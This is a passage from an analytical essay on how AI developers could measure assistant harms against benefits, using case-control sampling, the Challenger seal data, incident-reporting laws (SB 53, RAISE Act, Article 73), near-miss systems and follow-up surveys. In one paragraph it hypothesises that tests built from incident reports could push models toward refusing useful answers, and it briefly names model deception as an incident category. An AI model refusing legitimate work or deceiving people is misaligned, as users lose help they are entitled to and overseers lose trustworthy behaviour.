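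Suppose a developer reviews 20 harmful conversations and finds that in 18 of them, the assistant gave advice without first asking a question. Whether this habit is linked to the harm depends on how often it also occurs in conversations that went well. If the assistant skipped the question in 90% of those too, the habit is unrelated to the harm. If it skipped the question in only half of them, the odds of harm are nine times as high without a question, and the habit is worth changing.

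The developer can make this comparison without knowing the rate of harm, for the same reason that uneven sampling did not distort the estimated effects in Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal's medical studies. The developer needs only the incident reports and a random sample of ordinary uses. The method assumes that people are equally likely to report harm whether or not the assistant asked a question.

The 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows what records of ordinary cases can add. The night before the launch, engineers and managers debated whether cold weather would damage the rubber seals in the rocket boosters. They looked only at earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no clear link with temperature, because damage had occurred on both warm and cool days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage and found that seals had shown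 heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above.

*Challenger* also supports an objection to Hollnagel, which is that a good outcome can be luck. Earlier shuttle flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA came to accept the damage as normal. Similarly, a developer who copies whatever the assistant did in successful conversations may also copy risky behavior that happened to cause no harm.

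Other critics question how much the idea adds. Nancy Leveson, in *Safety III* (2020), replies that Hollnagel attacks a caricature, because safety engineers have long analysed hazards before accidents happen. Dominic Cooper, in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), finds little evidence that organisations become safer after adopting Hollnagel's approach. These are serious objections to replacing the study of failures, but they have less force against sampling some successes for comparison, as epidemiologists ordinarily do.

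With chat assistants, someone would also have to check the sampled conversations, as in audits of unrated ones, before counting them as successes.

### Whether incident reports reach training

The link between formal incident reports and AI training is undocumented. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described some of what their models learn from, including kept edits, thumbs ratings and annotators' choices. Those descriptions don't include reports to regulators or entries in incident databases. OpenAI built new mental-health tests around conversations its models had handled badly, so known failures can shape evaluations, but it did not link those tests to formal reports.

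The laws don't require such a link either. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the response. Article 73 goes further by requiring an investigation, a risk assessment and "corrective action", which could include retraining. During the investigation, a company must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does, would need to keep a copy of the version involved.

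If incident reports influence training, they probably do so indirectly. Staff read about an incident, write a rule or test to prevent a repeat, and train the model to satisfy it, rather than using the report itself as a reward. Ten years of reports could yield hundreds of tests for harmful answers and none for useful answers that the model withheld. Each new version of the model would then face more tests that it could easily pass by refusing to answer. This could plausibly make models too cautious, but nobody has published evidence that it does, and California's confidentiality rules would make such evidence hard for outsiders to find.

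### Ways to record what is missing

The easiest addition to incident reports would be a count of uses. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require companies to report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Neither law requires a count of how often people had used the model for similar tasks. New York could add this count without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider further reporting requirements that improve safety and transparency. Companies might call the figures trade secrets, which both states leave out of their yearly summaries, though a rounded figure might be acceptable.

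The unit used for a harm rate also matters. If harm arises mostly in very long conversations, as OpenAI's account of its failing safeguards suggests, millions of short exchanges would dilute a rate per message. A rate per user per month, or one for long conversations only, would be more informative.

Near-miss reports would give developers more cases to learn from before anyone is hurt. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Of SB 53's four categories of incident, only deception by a model can apply without actual harm. Near misses are still failures, though, so reporting more of them would improve the record of danger without adding to the record of benefit.

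Scheduled follow-up can measure both harms and benefits. Britain's Drug Safety Research Unit has used prescriptions to identify thousands of people starting a new medicine, then asked their doctors months later about any health events, whether or not anyone suspected the drug. Many doctors never returned the form, but the unit knew how many it had sent. An AI developer could similarly choose conversations at random and ask those users a month later what they did and how it turned out. The British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o suggests that this can work when people have agreed to take part.

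Follow-up can't replace incident reports, because serious harms are too rare for it to detect reliably. If a developer follows up n users and finds no serious harm, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 10 per million, the figure for assistant B, would take about 300,000 users. A sample of 3,000 could still measure common benefits and milder harms fairly well, while the developer relied on incident reports to learn of rare, serious harms.

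A structured report of benefit could record what the user did because of the advice, what they would otherwise have done, what happened, and whether any record supports the account. If an assistant told someone to see a doctor about a mole, a useful report would include the diagnosis and whether the person already had an appointment. Without that last detail, the developer could credit the assistant with a visit that was already scheduled.

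Companies also have a motive to collect flattering stories. An open invitation to report benefits would attract their most enthusiastic users, much as the petition to keep GPT-4o did, and would replace one biased sample with another. Asking a random sample of users the same questions about both harm and benefit would avoid most of that problem. An outside body could draw the sample so that companies couldn't choose whom to ask.
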